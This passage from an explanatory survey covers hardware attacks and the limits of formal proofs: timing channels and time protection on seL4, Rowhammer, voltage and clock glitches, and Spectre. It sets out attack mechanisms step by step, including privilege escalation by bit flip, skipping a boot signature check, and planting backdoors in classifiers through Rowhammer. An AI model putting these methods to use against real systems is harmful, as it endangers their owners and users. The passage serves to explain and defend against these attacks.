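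The developers argue that listing their assumptions reduces what people must check by other means from many thousands of lines of code to a few small, specific pieces. This is convincing for the assembly and boot code, which a reviewer can read in full, but less so for side channels. Reading cannot confirm that a model includes every channel, and the developers already know that theirs doesn't. Users need to know how much information leaks, which someone has to measure.

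### Leaks measured on seL4

*The Last Mile* (Cock, Ge and colleagues, 2014) reports about 2,000 hours of observations of seL4 on six processors, five Arm and one Intel. In the main experiment, a sender and a receiver take turns on one core and share no memory. The receiver fills the cache with its own data and goes through it repeatedly, one cache line at a time. During its turn, the sender accesses a chosen number of its own cache lines, which pushes some of the receiver's out of the cache. The receiver must then fetch those lines again from main memory, so it gets through fewer lines before its time slice ends.

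On the Exynos4412, a Samsung chip, each observation conveyed about 7 bits, and at about 333 observations a second the channel carried about 2,400 bits per second. The receiver did not need a clock, because seL4's scheduler gave every program time slices of equal length, which served as one. The experiment used a cooperating sender, which is the worst case, but the Spectre attacks of 2018 later showed that an attacker can make non-malicious code act as the sender.

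Cock and colleagues tested two defences. Instruction-based scheduling ends each slice after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time. A program slowed by cache misses gets a longer slice and does the same amount of work, so it cannot detect the delay unless it has another clock. Cache colouring divides the cache between partitions. A line's place in the cache depends on certain bits of its memory address. On the Exynos, four of these bits are also part of the page number, which the operating system controls, so memory falls into 2⁴ = 16 groups, called colours, that never compete for the same place in the cache. The system gives each partition its own colours.

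The table shows the capacity that remained, in bits per second:

| Processor and year of release | No defence | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31, 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| Intel E6550, 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730, 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358, 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6, 2011 | 2,100 | – | 12 |
| Exynos4412, 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

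Both defences worked well on the simpler cores and worse on the complex ones. The leak of 400 bits per second on the Exynos came from the timing of the interrupt that ends each slice. The receiver's loop takes ten instructions, so a slice of 100,000 instructions should always end after exactly 10,000 cache lines. But the interrupt came about 120 cycles late when the sender did nothing, and less late the more cache misses the sender caused, so the length of the delay revealed what the sender had done. The core apparently delayed the interrupt until the stream of instructions paused.

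Every processor still leaked information with cache colouring in place. One cause on the Arm chips was the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recent address translations that colouring does not divide. Emptying the TLB at every switch reduced the Exynos leak only from 27 to 25 bits per second, and the team could not find the source of the rest. At 25 bits per second, a 1,024-bit key would leak in about 40 seconds.

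Cock and colleagues had also been using the processor's cycle counter for measurements, expecting it to be accurate. On the AM3358, it appeared to miss a cycle whenever the processor mispredicted a branch. The sender could influence these mispredictions, which created a new channel of 1,100 bits per second.

A further experiment tested remote attacks on OpenSSL running on seL4. OpenSSL took slightly different times to reject two kinds of altered packet, a weakness known as Lucky Thirteen. An attacker on an adjacent machine could tell the two apart almost every time. An attacker in Oregon, with the target in Sydney, could guess correctly from a single measurement more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With OpenSSL's constant-time fix, an attacker on the adjacent machine still guessed correctly 62 per cent of the time. When the team instead made the system hold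 every reply until a set time, the figure fell to 57 per cent, with less delay than OpenSSL's fix.

### Partition, flush and pad

*Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2019) combined colouring and fixed delays into a general design. Operating systems already provide memory protection, which stops one program from reading another's data. Time protection is meant to stop one partition's activity from affecting how fast another runs.

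1. **Partition what can be partitioned.** The system gives each partition its own colours in the large caches outside the core. The kernel needs the same treatment, because its code also occupies the cache. When Ge and colleagues coloured the programs' memory but let them share a kernel, one program could signal to another by its choice of system calls, at 395 bits per second. Their design therefore gives each partition its own copy of the kernel.
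2. **Flush the rest.** Colouring cannot divide the small caches inside the core, the TLB or the branch predictors. The kernel resets them whenever it switches partitions.
3. **Pad the switch.** A flush takes longer if the outgoing program has modified many cache lines, because the processor must first write them back to memory. The program could send a message through the length of the flush. The kernel therefore waits until the worst-case time has passed. On the Arm board, Ge and colleagues set the wait to 62.5 microseconds from the timer interrupt, so the next partition starts at the same moment whether the flush was quick or slow.

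About nine kilobytes of kernel data still had to be shared, mostly for scheduling and interrupts. The kernel read all of it in a fixed order at every switch, which was supposed to leave the data in the same cache state each time.

Ge and colleagues tested the design on an Intel Haswell processor and an older Arm chip. They measured leaks in bits per observation and compared each result with what random noise would produce. On the Arm chip, they could not distinguish any measured leak from noise. On the Intel chip, the leak through the innermost data cache fell from 4 bits to less than a thousandth of a bit, but the leak through the second-level cache fell only from 2.7 bits to 0.05. Most of the remainder came from the data prefetcher, which uses past accesses to predict what a program will need next. With the data prefetcher switched off, about 0.006 bits remained, probably because of an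 instruction prefetcher that can't be switched off.

The slowdown was modest. A switch took about 30 microseconds, or 0.3 per cent of a ten-millisecond time slice. A set of test programs, each given half the cache, ran 3.4 per cent slower on average on Intel and 1.1 per cent slower on Arm.

The main obstacle was missing hardware support. The Intel chip had an instruction to empty all its caches at once, which was too slow, but none to empty just the innermost ones. The kernel had to push out their contents by reading and jumping through large blocks of memory, a method that depends on undocumented rules about which line the cache replaces. Newer Arm cores held internal state that no documented instruction could clear. Neither family could divide the bandwidth of the connections between cores, so Ge and colleagues excluded covert channels between programs running on different cores at the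 same time. They called for a new contract between hardware and software, under which an operating system could partition or flush every shared resource. (A leakage contract only describes leaks, whereas this one would let the system close them.)

Because RISC-V has open processor designs that researchers can modify, a group at ETH Zurich was able to add an instruction called fence.t to a RISC-V core. It resets all the microarchitectural state inside the core and then waits until a set time, so it does both the flushing and the padding. Buckley and colleagues report that it needed 0.4 per cent more silicon and took no longer than emptying the innermost data cache. On that processor it closed every known timing channel of the kind they study.

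### Proving time protection without modelling the cache

Buckley and colleagues' proof of time protection does not need an exact model of the hardware's timing. Manufacturers do not publish the details, and a complete model would be too complex to reason about. The proof uses an over-approximation, a model that allows at least every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. It keeps a set of touched addresses, which contains every address the kernel might use, and covers every sequence of accesses within that set, so there is no need to predict the order in which the kernel reads and writes memory. If the set is {1, 2}, the proof covers reading 1 and then writing 2, writing 2 and then reading 1, and any longer sequence of reads and writes to those addresses. The set can safely include addresses that the kernel never uses, as long as they all belong to the partition that is running.

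The model makes the worst-case assumption that a running partition may leave its secrets anywhere in the core, anywhere in its own share of the outer cache, and in the time at which its slice ends. The switch then flushes the core and pads the time, and no other partition can observe that share of the cache, so the next partition cannot learn the secrets.

This approach requires no knowledge of how a branch predictor works. It would even cover a feature nobody has thought of, as long as the flush resets it. In that respect it resembles the quantum key protocol whose proof assumes nothing about the detectors. But if partitions shared a feature that the system neither flushed nor partitioned, the model would again leave out that feature's effects.

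The main theorem is that a kernel keeps secrets in the extended model, which includes caches and time, if it meets three conditions. The conditions are that it keeps secrets in the ordinary model with touched addresses added, touches only the running partition's addresses, and carries out the switch correctly. Buckley and colleagues proved the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker used for seL4, but did not prove that seL4 meets the conditions.

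The hardware must also meet conditions, such as that the time to flush the core must depend only on what is inside the core. The theorem assumes a single core that runs one thread at a time, and partitions that never communicate. It does not cover channels such as heat and power use.

Formalising the design exposed a mistake. Reading the shared kernel data in a fixed order does not put the cache into a known state, because the result depends on the cache's replacement policy and previous contents. Buckley and colleagues concluded that no series of ordinary memory accesses can do this reliably without knowledge of that policy. They now expect to avoid the problem by giving each partition its own copy of almost all the shared data. The small remainder is public scheduling data, which the kernel always reads in the same order.

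### What remains unproved in 2026

Applying this theorem to seL4 has been slow. The existing proofs run to more than a million lines, and many assume that reading memory changes nothing. Once the model records touched addresses, every read changes the record, and those proofs break. By 2023 Buckley and colleagues had repaired some of them but had made little progress on the refinement proofs. The work stopped when an Australian grant ran out and restarted in 2025 with German funding, according to the Trustworthy Systems research group's project page, *Time Protection*.

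In the June talk *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, Sison (2026) counted more than 685 breakages still to repair under the original plan. The team now fixes a set of permitted addresses in advance instead of updating the record at each access, and aims to prove that the kernel's references to objects never point outside that set. Sison described that proof as in progress for the abstract specification. The refinement to C comes next, and will be harder because the C code uses addresses that do not exist in the specification.

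The three original theorems and the conditional theorem about time protection still hold. But nobody has yet proved that seL4's C code enforces time protection, even for partitions that never communicate.

Most real systems need some communication, but allowing it in one direction can leak information in the other. Suppose S may send data to T through a shared page of memory, but T may send nothing back. When T reads the page, it can push other lines of that page out of the cache. S's next access is then slow, so S can detect that T has been reading. The kernel could prevent this by flushing just the shared part of the outer cache at each switch. In a July 2026 abstract, *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison reports that the team's RISC-V platform now has fence.t and a cache that supports this partial flush. The developers are still building the communication mechanism and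 have not yet verified it.

The proof also assumes that fence.t works as described. PlanV, a company in Munich, plans to verify its hardware implementation, and a RISC-V task group is considering adding the instruction to the standard instruction set.

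## Rowhammer and faults caused by software, 2014 to 2026

Nearly every proof about a program relies on the rule that writing to one address in memory leaves all the others unchanged. If m is the contents of memory before a program writes the value v to address a, and m′ is the contents afterwards, then

m′(a) = v, and m′(b) = m(b) for every other address b.

Proofs about programs use the rule that a store changes only the variable it writes to and a read changes nothing. If a program stores 1 in x and then 2 in y, the rule lets a proof conclude that x is still 1. Without it, any store might change any variable, and one could prove hardly anything. seL4's proofs rely on this rule through their assumption that the hardware works.

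In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) demonstrated the Rowhammer effect, in which a program changes data at addresses it never wrote to by reading from other addresses many times. Most of the memory modules they tested were vulnerable.

### Draining charge from a neighbouring row

A computer's main memory is usually dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The capacitors form rows, grouped into banks, and a wire called the wordline runs along each row. To read a row, the chip opens it by raising the voltage on its wordline. This connects the whole row to a buffer, which reads the charge and then restores it. Only one row in a bank can be open at a time, so a program that alternates between reading two rows in the same bank makes the chip open and close both repeatedly. The charge also leaks away, so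 computers using the DDR3 memory of the time refreshed every row once every 64 milliseconds.

Each time a wordline's voltage rises and falls, it disturbs the neighbouring rows, and some of their cells leak charge faster. If this happens often enough between two refreshes, a cell loses enough charge to flip its bit. Kim and colleagues tested 129 DDR3 modules from three manufacturers and found these errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. The most sensitive module they examined closely needed 139,000 activations of one row to flip a bit. At one activation every 55 nanoseconds, that takes less than 8 of the 64 milliseconds between refreshes.

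The team also ran an ordinary program on an Intel computer, which only read from memory, alternating between pairs of rows. Over two runs, the program flipped 22,871 bits in a two-gigabyte module. When it read from a single row instead, the row stayed open, its wordline did not toggle, and no bits flipped.

Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb one another, and they screened their products for it. But the models used to reason about programs left the effect out. Its physics is still hard to model. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (Mutlu, 2026) found that existing device models disagreed with measurements on basic points, and that new simulations were needed to reproduce what real chips do. A verifier therefore can't simply extend the memory model with a formula that predicts which bits will flip.

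### From one flipped bit to control of the machine

Kim and colleagues expected that, with some engineering, a malicious program could use these errors to take over a computer. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) wrote such a program for Linux. The processor looks up each address a program uses in a page table, whose entries specify the corresponding physical page and whether the program may write there. Only the kernel may change page tables, which keeps programs out of each other's memory.

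The attacking program first made the kernel create enough page tables to fill most of the physical memory. It then hammered the rows near a cell it already knew to be weak. When a bit flipped in the page number stored in a page table entry, the entry pointed to a different physical page, probably another of the program's own page tables. The program could then write to that page table as if it were ordinary data and give itself access to any page in the machine, including the kernel's. The 2003 attack on the Java virtual machine had to wait for a random error, but Rowhammer flips tend to recur in the same cells, so an attacker can look for a useful one in advance.

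Linux has no proof of correctness, but the attack did not depend on a bug in it, and a verified kernel on the same hardware would have no better protection. A kernel proof typically shows that every step preserves some invariant I, such as "each page-table entry points to memory that the program may use":

if I holds in state s, and the system can step from s to s′, then I holds in s′.

The steps in the model are kernel operations, program instructions and interrupts. A bit flip is not one of those steps, but it also changes the state and makes the invariant I false. The implication still holds for every step in the model. After the flip, the kernel may carry out each instruction exactly as the proof describes, but it starts from a state that the proof does not cover.

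Seaborn and Dullien also attacked Native Client, a Google system for running untrusted machine code in a browser. Before a program ran, a validator rejected it unless its instructions followed strict safety rules. The attack flipped bits in code that the validator had already approved. One flip could change which register a jump instruction used, letting the program jump to an address the rules were meant to exclude. The attack could exploit 13 per cent of the possible flips in the code it targeted. The program could read its own code, so it could check each flip and keep hammering if the flip was useless.

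Google changed the validator to reject the instruction that flushes data from the cache. Without a flush, repeated reads normally come from the cache instead of the DRAM. Seaborn and Dullien warned that there might be other ways to bypass the cache, and *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017), a doctoral thesis, describes one. A script in a web page can use ordinary reads to push data out of the cache fast enough to flip bits.

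### More refreshes, error correction and row tracking

Seaborn and Dullien saw bit flips on 15 of 29 laptops, though they did not consider the sample representative. On one laptop, a firmware update increased the time to the first flip from less than five minutes to almost 40. They suspected that the update made the computer refresh its memory more often. Kim and colleagues had found that the worst module needed a refresh every 8.2 milliseconds to eliminate all errors, nearly eight times the normal rate. Refreshing that often leaves less time for memory accesses.

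Error-correcting memory, which Govindavajhala and Appel had recommended in 2003, offers more protection. Kim and colleagues counted the 64-bit words in their worst module by how many bits hammering could flip:

| Bits that flipped in the word | Number of words | What the code guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,709,721 | Correction |
| 2 | 181,856 | Detection |
| 3 | 2,248 | Nothing |
| 4 | 18 | Nothing |

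The code would repair about 98 per cent of these words, but an attacker can search for the others. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that the search causes detectable errors, so a machine that reports them may expose the attacker.

From DDR4 onwards, manufacturers built a defence called target row refresh into memory chips. The chip samples which rows the computer activates most and gives their neighbours an extra refresh, but it can track only a few rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes how attackers exploited this limit. TRRespass (2020) hammered many rows at once, so that some escaped the tracker. Because the chip samples only at certain moments, Blacksmith (2022) accessed decoy rows at those moments and the rows next to its target in between. Meanwhile, smaller cells had made memory more sensitive. The lowest number of activations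 that caused a bit flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 to about 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, the low-power memory used in phones.

DDR5 at first seemed harder to attack. ZenHammer (2024) flipped bits on only one of ten DDR5 modules, but *TFL* (2026) describes how Phoenix (2025) then made the flips reliable. To evade the tracker on DDR5, an attacker must stay synchronized with the chip's refreshes for a long time. Phoenix detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits on all 15 modules its developers tested, all made by SK Hynix. Target row refresh had worked against steady hammering of a few rows. Its designers kept the details secret, which delayed attackers until they worked out the sampling schedule by experiment.

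The DDR5 standard now includes a more systematic defence, per-row activation counting, which gives each row its own counter and raises an alert when the count gets too high. As *PVAC* (2026) explains, the reasoning is almost a theorem. If a row cannot flip its neighbours' bits in fewer than N activations, and the chip always refreshes those neighbours before the count reaches N, then no bits flip, whatever pattern of decoys an attacker uses.

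The argument assumes that the designers have chosen a safe N and that only the number of activations matters. *JENGA* (2026) lists two other ways reading can disturb memory, RowPress and ColumnDisturb. In RowPress, a row that stays open for a long time can flip its neighbours' bits after far fewer activations. A plain counter does not record how long each activation lasted, so the designers must lower N or count long activations more than once. *JENGA* also shows that an attacker can exploit counter-based defences to disrupt the predictable timing that real-time systems need.

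As of 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used per-row counting. Antipov's *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* (2026) reported in October that AMD had adopted a simpler defence against Rowhammer that slowed down DDR5 memory, although no attacks were known outside research.

### Graphics memory and neural networks

Most neural networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own kind of DRAM. GPUHammer was the first successful Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. With error correction switched off, Lin and colleagues found eight bit flips in the four banks they hammered, but one of them was enough to ruin a network.

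A network's weights are numbers, often stored in a 16-bit format with five bits for the exponent. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, far larger than the other values in the calculation. Across five image-recognition networks, a single bit flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 per cent. In the worst case, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A proof about how the network responds to its inputs would not cover the altered network, because it applies only to the original weights.

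Damage of this kind is easy to notice, but an attacker can also choose flips that leave normal behaviour mostly intact. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) used Rowhammer to plant backdoors in two small image classifiers. The attacker maps the weak cells of a particular memory chip, then arranges the model's weights so that flips in those cells produce the backdoor. On three DDR4 chips, close to 90 per cent of images containing the attacker's trigger had the intended effect, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83 per cent. *JITterFlip* (2026) flips a single bit in the software that runs a language model, rather than changing the model's weights.

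Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction, which was enough to stop GPUHammer. Several attacks in 2026 did more than damage neural networks. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gained higher privileges by corrupting the GPU's page tables. These attacks still caused too few flips to defeat error correction. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then found in *GPUThor* that the card's memory applied its row-refresh defence only about once every 72 refresh intervals. Earlier attacks had wasted much of their effort by hammering decoys as often as the rows that mattered. GPUThor hammers the important rows heavily for five intervals and visits only decoys in the sixth. On four Nvidia cards it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

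The cards use the same kind of error-correcting code on blocks of 16 bytes. With error correction off, the researchers found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. They then switched it on for the A6000, the only card where they could, and recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. In the silent case, three flips matched the pattern of a single error elsewhere, so the attempted correction flipped a fourth bit and the program kept running.

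Even a detected error was exploitable, because the card took about ten milliseconds to stop the running programs after detecting two flips, and a program could still use the corrupted data in that time. The attack needed less than one millisecond to overwrite a record of the program's privileges in the computer's main memory. This version works only if the computer has not enabled a hardware unit that restricts which memory the card can reach, but the silent corruption worked even with that unit enabled. Finding suitable flips took four days, and the final stage took under two minutes. GPUThor did not work on the newer cards or the other types of graphics memory the team tested. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

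### Changing the voltage or the clock

Rowhammer changes stored data. Other attacks make the processor itself miscalculate, by disturbing its power supply or its clock. At each tick of the clock, registers store the results that the logic circuits have just produced. The results are right only if

time between ticks ≥ time for the signals to pass through the logic and settle.

A faster clock leaves less time for a signal to reach the next register, and a lower voltage slows the transistors, so the signal takes longer to arrive. If the signal needs more time than the clock allows, the register may store a value before it is ready. The ISA describes instructions that always complete correctly, so a model based on it leaves out this timing requirement.

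A brief disturbance of this kind is called a glitch, and a common target is the code that runs when a device starts. This code checks the manufacturer's signature on the main software before running it:

    r = verify(image)
    if r ≠ OK then halt
    run(image)

It is easy to prove that an image with an invalid signature never runs. For such an image, *verify* returns something other than OK, so the second line halts the device before it reaches the third. But if a glitch makes the processor skip the second line, the image runs, even though the attacker has not forged a signature or found a bug in *verify*. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the processor executes the second line after the first.

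Hobbyists used a glitch of this kind on Microsoft's Xbox 360 in 2011. They slowed down the processor and sent its reset input a pulse too short to restart it properly. If the pulse was timed correctly, a comparison in the boot code wrongly showed that the next piece of software matched its expected fingerprint, and the console could then run software that Microsoft had not approved.

Attacks that caused faults by changing a processor's frequency or voltage usually required physical access to the device. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo removed this requirement in *CLKSCREW* (2017). Phones save power by letting software adjust the processor's frequency and voltage, and the Nexus 6 hardware did not prevent unsafe combinations. The researchers assumed an attacker who already controlled the phone's main operating system but not TrustZone, a protected area that Arm processors reserve for sensitive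 code. By running the processor too fast for its voltage at chosen moments, they caused errors in TrustZone's calculations. They recovered an AES key from TrustZone and made its signature check accept code they had signed themselves.

*Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar attack to Intel's SGX, which is meant to protect a program even from the operating system. SGX encrypts the program's memory and checks it for tampering, but the attack caused errors inside the processor, after the data had passed those checks. Lowering the voltage slightly made some multiplications give wrong results. One faulty RSA signature was then enough to recover the key, by the method from the 1990s. The researchers also showed that code without bugs could read or write outside its own arrays, because compilers use multiplication to work out where an array element is stored. A proof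 of memory safety for the code would not have prevented this. Intel released updates that let owners disable software control of the voltage, and that let remote users of SGX check whether it was disabled.

### Proofs that include faults

A verifier can add faults to the model. The usual way is to allow up to k faults of a stated kind, at any moments the attacker likes, and prove that the system is still secure. For the boot code, the kind might be a skipped instruction, with k = 1. The three-line version fails this test. A longer version passes it, if each line counts as one instruction:

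    1  r = FAIL
    2  r = verify(image)
    3  if r ≠ OK then halt
    4  if r ≠ OK then halt
    5  run(image)

The theorem is that an image with an invalid signature never runs if the processor skips at most one line. The proof covers each line. Skipping line 1 does no harm, because line 2 overwrites r. Skipping line 2 leaves r at FAIL, so line 3 halts the device. If the processor skips line 3, line 4 halts the device. The processor reaches line 4 only if it has skipped line 3, so it cannot also skip line 4. If it skips line 5, nothing runs.

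Researchers have proved similar results for much more general settings. In *Fault-tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (2007), Perry, Mackey and colleagues designed a language whose programs do their calculations twice and compare the results. They proved that if a program passes the type checker, no single fault of the kinds they modelled can make it produce a wrong output undetected. In *Formal verification of a software countermeasure against instruction skip attacks* (2014), Moro, Heydemann and colleagues replaced individual instructions with short sequences that have the same effect even if the processor skips any one instruction in the sequence.

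These proofs make attacks harder. If glitches are independent and each skips the intended instruction once in 100 attempts, an attacker who needs two skips in the same run will succeed only about once in 10,000. However, the protection makes programs longer and slower, and the proofs become harder as k grows. A run of 1,000 instructions has 1,000 places for one skip, 499,500 combinations of two, and more than 166 million combinations of three.

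The theorem no longer applies if there are more faults than it allows. Two skips can defeat the five-line program. The processor can skip both checks, or it can skip lines 1 and 2, leaving r with its previous value, which might be OK. Error-correcting memory has the same limit, since its guarantee covers at most two flips per block, and GPUThor produced three.

An attacker may also need fewer glitches than the number of faults in the model. Modern processors work on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. Yuce, Ghalaty and colleagues showed in *Software Fault Resistance is Futile* (2016) that one clock glitch can disturb several of them. Such a glitch defeated programs that executed each instruction two or even three times, because the copies were next to each other in the processor. A proof that treated the skips as independent would have made the attack seem much harder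 than it was.

A fault can also be a kind that the model leaves out. Suppose the five-line program represents OK as 1 and FAIL as 0. If one bit of r flips after line 2, both checks read the same wrong value and let the image run. The programmer can fix this by choosing codes for OK and FAIL that differ in many bits, but only if they consider bit flips as well as skips.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, demonstrated a kind of fault that error correction does not address. They built a small circuit board that fits between a server and its DDR5 memory and drops chosen writes. The board corrupts a write command so that the memory module rejects it, then blocks the module's warning. In the notation of the memory rule, the program writes v to address a, but m′(a) is still m(a). The old data and its check bits remain in place and still match, so the code detects no error.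 Memory encryption does not help either, because the old data decrypts correctly.

The attack needs brief physical access to the server, which a dishonest cloud provider or employee may have. Intel's TDX is meant to protect customers' virtual machines from the cloud provider, but the team used the attack to switch a protected machine into debugging mode and forge the evidence that customers use to check that the machine is genuine. To detect a missing write, the processor would have to check that the data is both valid and the most recent version, which neither TDX nor AMD's equivalent does.

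## Speculative execution and Spectre, 2018 to 2026

A fast processor often reaches a branch in a program before it has the data that decides which way to go. Suppose an instruction should run only if x is less than the size of an array, and the size is not in the cache. The processor guesses the path using its branch predictor, a record of how recent branches turned out, instead of waiting for main memory. It saves a copy of its registers and runs ahead along that path, which is called speculative execution. If the guess was right, the processor keeps the results and has saved time. Otherwise, it restores the registers and takes the other path.

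*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the instructions a processor runs after a wrong guess, and then discards, leave traces in the cache, and that an attacker can influence what those instructions read. Designers had regarded wrong guesses as harmless because they don't change the program's results.

### Reading past a bounds check

The simplest form of the attack needs two lines of code in the victim's program:

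    if x < size then
        y = table[data[x] * 256]

Suppose *data* holds 16 bytes, numbered 0 to 15, and the attacker supplies x, perhaps as an argument in a request to the kernel. A secret byte with the value 101 lies in the victim's memory, 5,000 bytes after the start of *data*.

1. **Training.** The attacker calls the code several times with valid values of x, so the predictor comes to expect that the check will succeed.
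2. **The wrong guess.** The attacker makes sure that *size* and *table* are not in the cache, then calls the code with x = 5,000. While the processor waits for *size*, it guesses that the check will succeed.
3. **The out-of-bounds read.** Running ahead, the processor reads *data[5000]* and gets 101.
4. **The trace.** It multiplies 101 by 256 and requests *table[25856]*, which brings that part of the table into the cache.
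5. **The rollback.** The value of *size* arrives. Since 5,000 is not less than 16, the processor discards y and restores its registers, but it leaves the cache as it is.
6. **The measurement.** The attacker times a read of *table[0]*, *table[256]*, *table[512]* and so on. Only the read at 25,856 is fast, and 25,856 / 256 = 101.

The factor of 256 gives each possible value of the secret its own cache line. An attacker who cannot read the table can still find which line was loaded by checking which other data it pushed out of the cache. Kocher and colleagues' test program read about 10 kilobytes per second on a laptop. Their JavaScript version read private memory of the Chrome process running it. The attack worked on processors from Intel and AMD and on Arm-based phone chips.

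The theorem that this code never reads outside *data* is still true, and its proof takes one line because the read comes after the check. In the ISA, an instruction either executes or does not, and the read of *data[5000]* does not execute. The chip still complies with its ISA too, because the out-of-bounds read never completes. If the contents of *data* are public, a check for constant-time code would also find nothing wrong, because no address depends on a secret in the ISA model.

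Earlier timing attacks exploited calculations that the program actually performed, so programmers could concentrate on protecting the code that handled secrets. Spectre can also expose data that no running calculation uses, but it only lets an attacker read data. Speculation leaves registers and memory as the ISA specifies, whereas a Rowhammer flip changes the state that a proof describes. Spectre therefore undermines the conclusion that secrets are safe, but not proofs that a program computes the right result or that an attacker cannot change its data.

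Meltdown, which researchers disclosed at about the same time, exploits a different weakness. An ordinary program that tries to read kernel memory triggers an error, but the affected Intel processors could pass the data to later instructions before acting on the error. Those instructions left a trace in the cache. Meltdown thus bypasses the hardware's permission check and doesn't need a mistrained predictor, whereas Spectre makes a victim read memory that the victim is allowed to read. Operating systems could block Meltdown with a patch called KAISER, but Kocher and colleagues pointed out that the patch does not stop Spectre.

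### Programming languages as a security boundary

Like the Java virtual machine, browsers and some cloud services rely on a programming language's type rules and bounds checks to keep untrusted code away from other data in the same memory. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues at Google, who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, argued that speculative execution defeats all confidentiality enforced this way.

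The instruction set architecture (ISA) hides some of a processor's state, such as the contents of the cache. A program can store a bit in that hidden state, erase every sign of it at the ISA level, and recover it later by measuring how long operations take.

Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that making the clock less precise slows the attacker down but cannot close the channel. On a 3 GHz processor, a read from the fastest cache might take 3 cycles and one from the next cache 12, a difference of 3 nanoseconds. A clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds cannot resolve this, but if the program repeats the setup and measurement about 334 times, the differences add up to more than one tick. They proved a general version of this result for any clock that keeps a steady average rate.

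Speculation supplies the secret to put into the channel. Combining the two gives what Mcilroy and colleagues call a universal read gadget, a procedure of the form

read(address, bit) → 0 or 1,

which obeys all the rules of the language and yet returns any bit of memory in the process. They claimed that an attacker can build one in most languages that offer a timer, on most processors of the time. This claim has a different standing from the result about clocks. It rests on attacks they built in C++, JavaScript and WebAssembly, a low-level language for web programs, and not on a proof about all languages.

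The team also tried to repair V8 in software. One defence multiplies the array index by 1 if it is in bounds and by 0 if it is not. In the example, the processor would still mispredict, but it would read *data[0]* instead of *data[5000]*. Mcilroy and colleagues sketched a proof that, under a broader version of this defence, the program could speculatively read only addresses that it could also read in normal execution, or address 0, which must not hold a secret.

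That proof's model includes wrong guesses about branches, but it omits wrong guesses about whether a read depends on an earlier write that has not finished. When a processor makes this mistake, the read briefly returns an old value, which an attacker may have chosen. The team knew of this form of the attack, called variant 4, and reported that it "defeats everything we could think of". The multiplication has no effect in normal execution, and an engineer improving V8's compiler unwittingly removed some of the protections.

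Stopping speculation at every branch made a standard set of JavaScript tests take 2.8 times as long. Masking array indices slowed the tests by only 10 per cent, and a broader form of masking by 19 per cent, but neither gave complete protection. Chrome therefore switched to putting different websites in separate processes, so that the hardware keeps their memory apart.

### Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript on servers close to their users, continued to put thousands of customers in one process. Separate processes would have started more slowly and used more resources. Cloudflare instead stopped the clock that scripts could read while they were calculating, banned shared memory and multiple threads, and monitored scripts for signs of Spectre, moving suspicious ones into their own processes. In 2021, an attack on the service leaked only 120 bits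 per hour.

*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaked data at 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate, with 99.16 per cent accuracy. The team, which included Cloudflare employees, got around the stopped clock by asking another server for the time before and after each measurement. They amplified a difference of a few nanoseconds enough to detect it over a network, using a pattern of memory accesses that keeps hitting the cache if a certain line is absent and keeps missing if it is present. After many thousands of repetitions, the two cases differed by a median of 1.17 milliseconds.

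The monitoring failed for two reasons. It isolated a script only after the script had finished, and the attackers could keep one running for more than 20 hours by sending it messages. It also counted branch mispredictions relative to a measure of how much code the script used, and the constant network traffic raised that measure, so the attack looked like an ordinary busy program. Schwarzl and colleagues regard both flaws as limits of this kind of detection rather than programming errors.

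They set up a script to stand in for another customer's and used the attack to steal a login token from it. Reading a 300-byte token takes 200 seconds at 12 bits per second. At 120 bits per hour it would take 20 hours, which barely fits between the daily restarts of Cloudflare's machines. The earlier attack could avoid detection if slowed to 1 bit per hour, but would then need 100 days.

The experiments ran at night on lightly loaded machines, which favoured the attacker. *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, by Schwarzl and Pedersen, reports that Cloudflare fixed the weakness before publication and found no sign that anyone had exploited it. Since September 2025, the service has used hardware keys that block one customer's code from reading another's memory within the same process. It also removed the kind of pointer the attack relied on and improved its monitoring.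 Schwarzl and Pedersen do not consider the hardware keys or the change to pointers a complete defence against Spectre.

### A proof about random memory layout

Operating systems such as Linux load their kernel at a random address each time they start. A bug may let an attacker make the kernel read or run whatever is at a chosen address, but the attacker must guess where anything useful is. A wrong guess usually hits empty memory and causes a fatal error.

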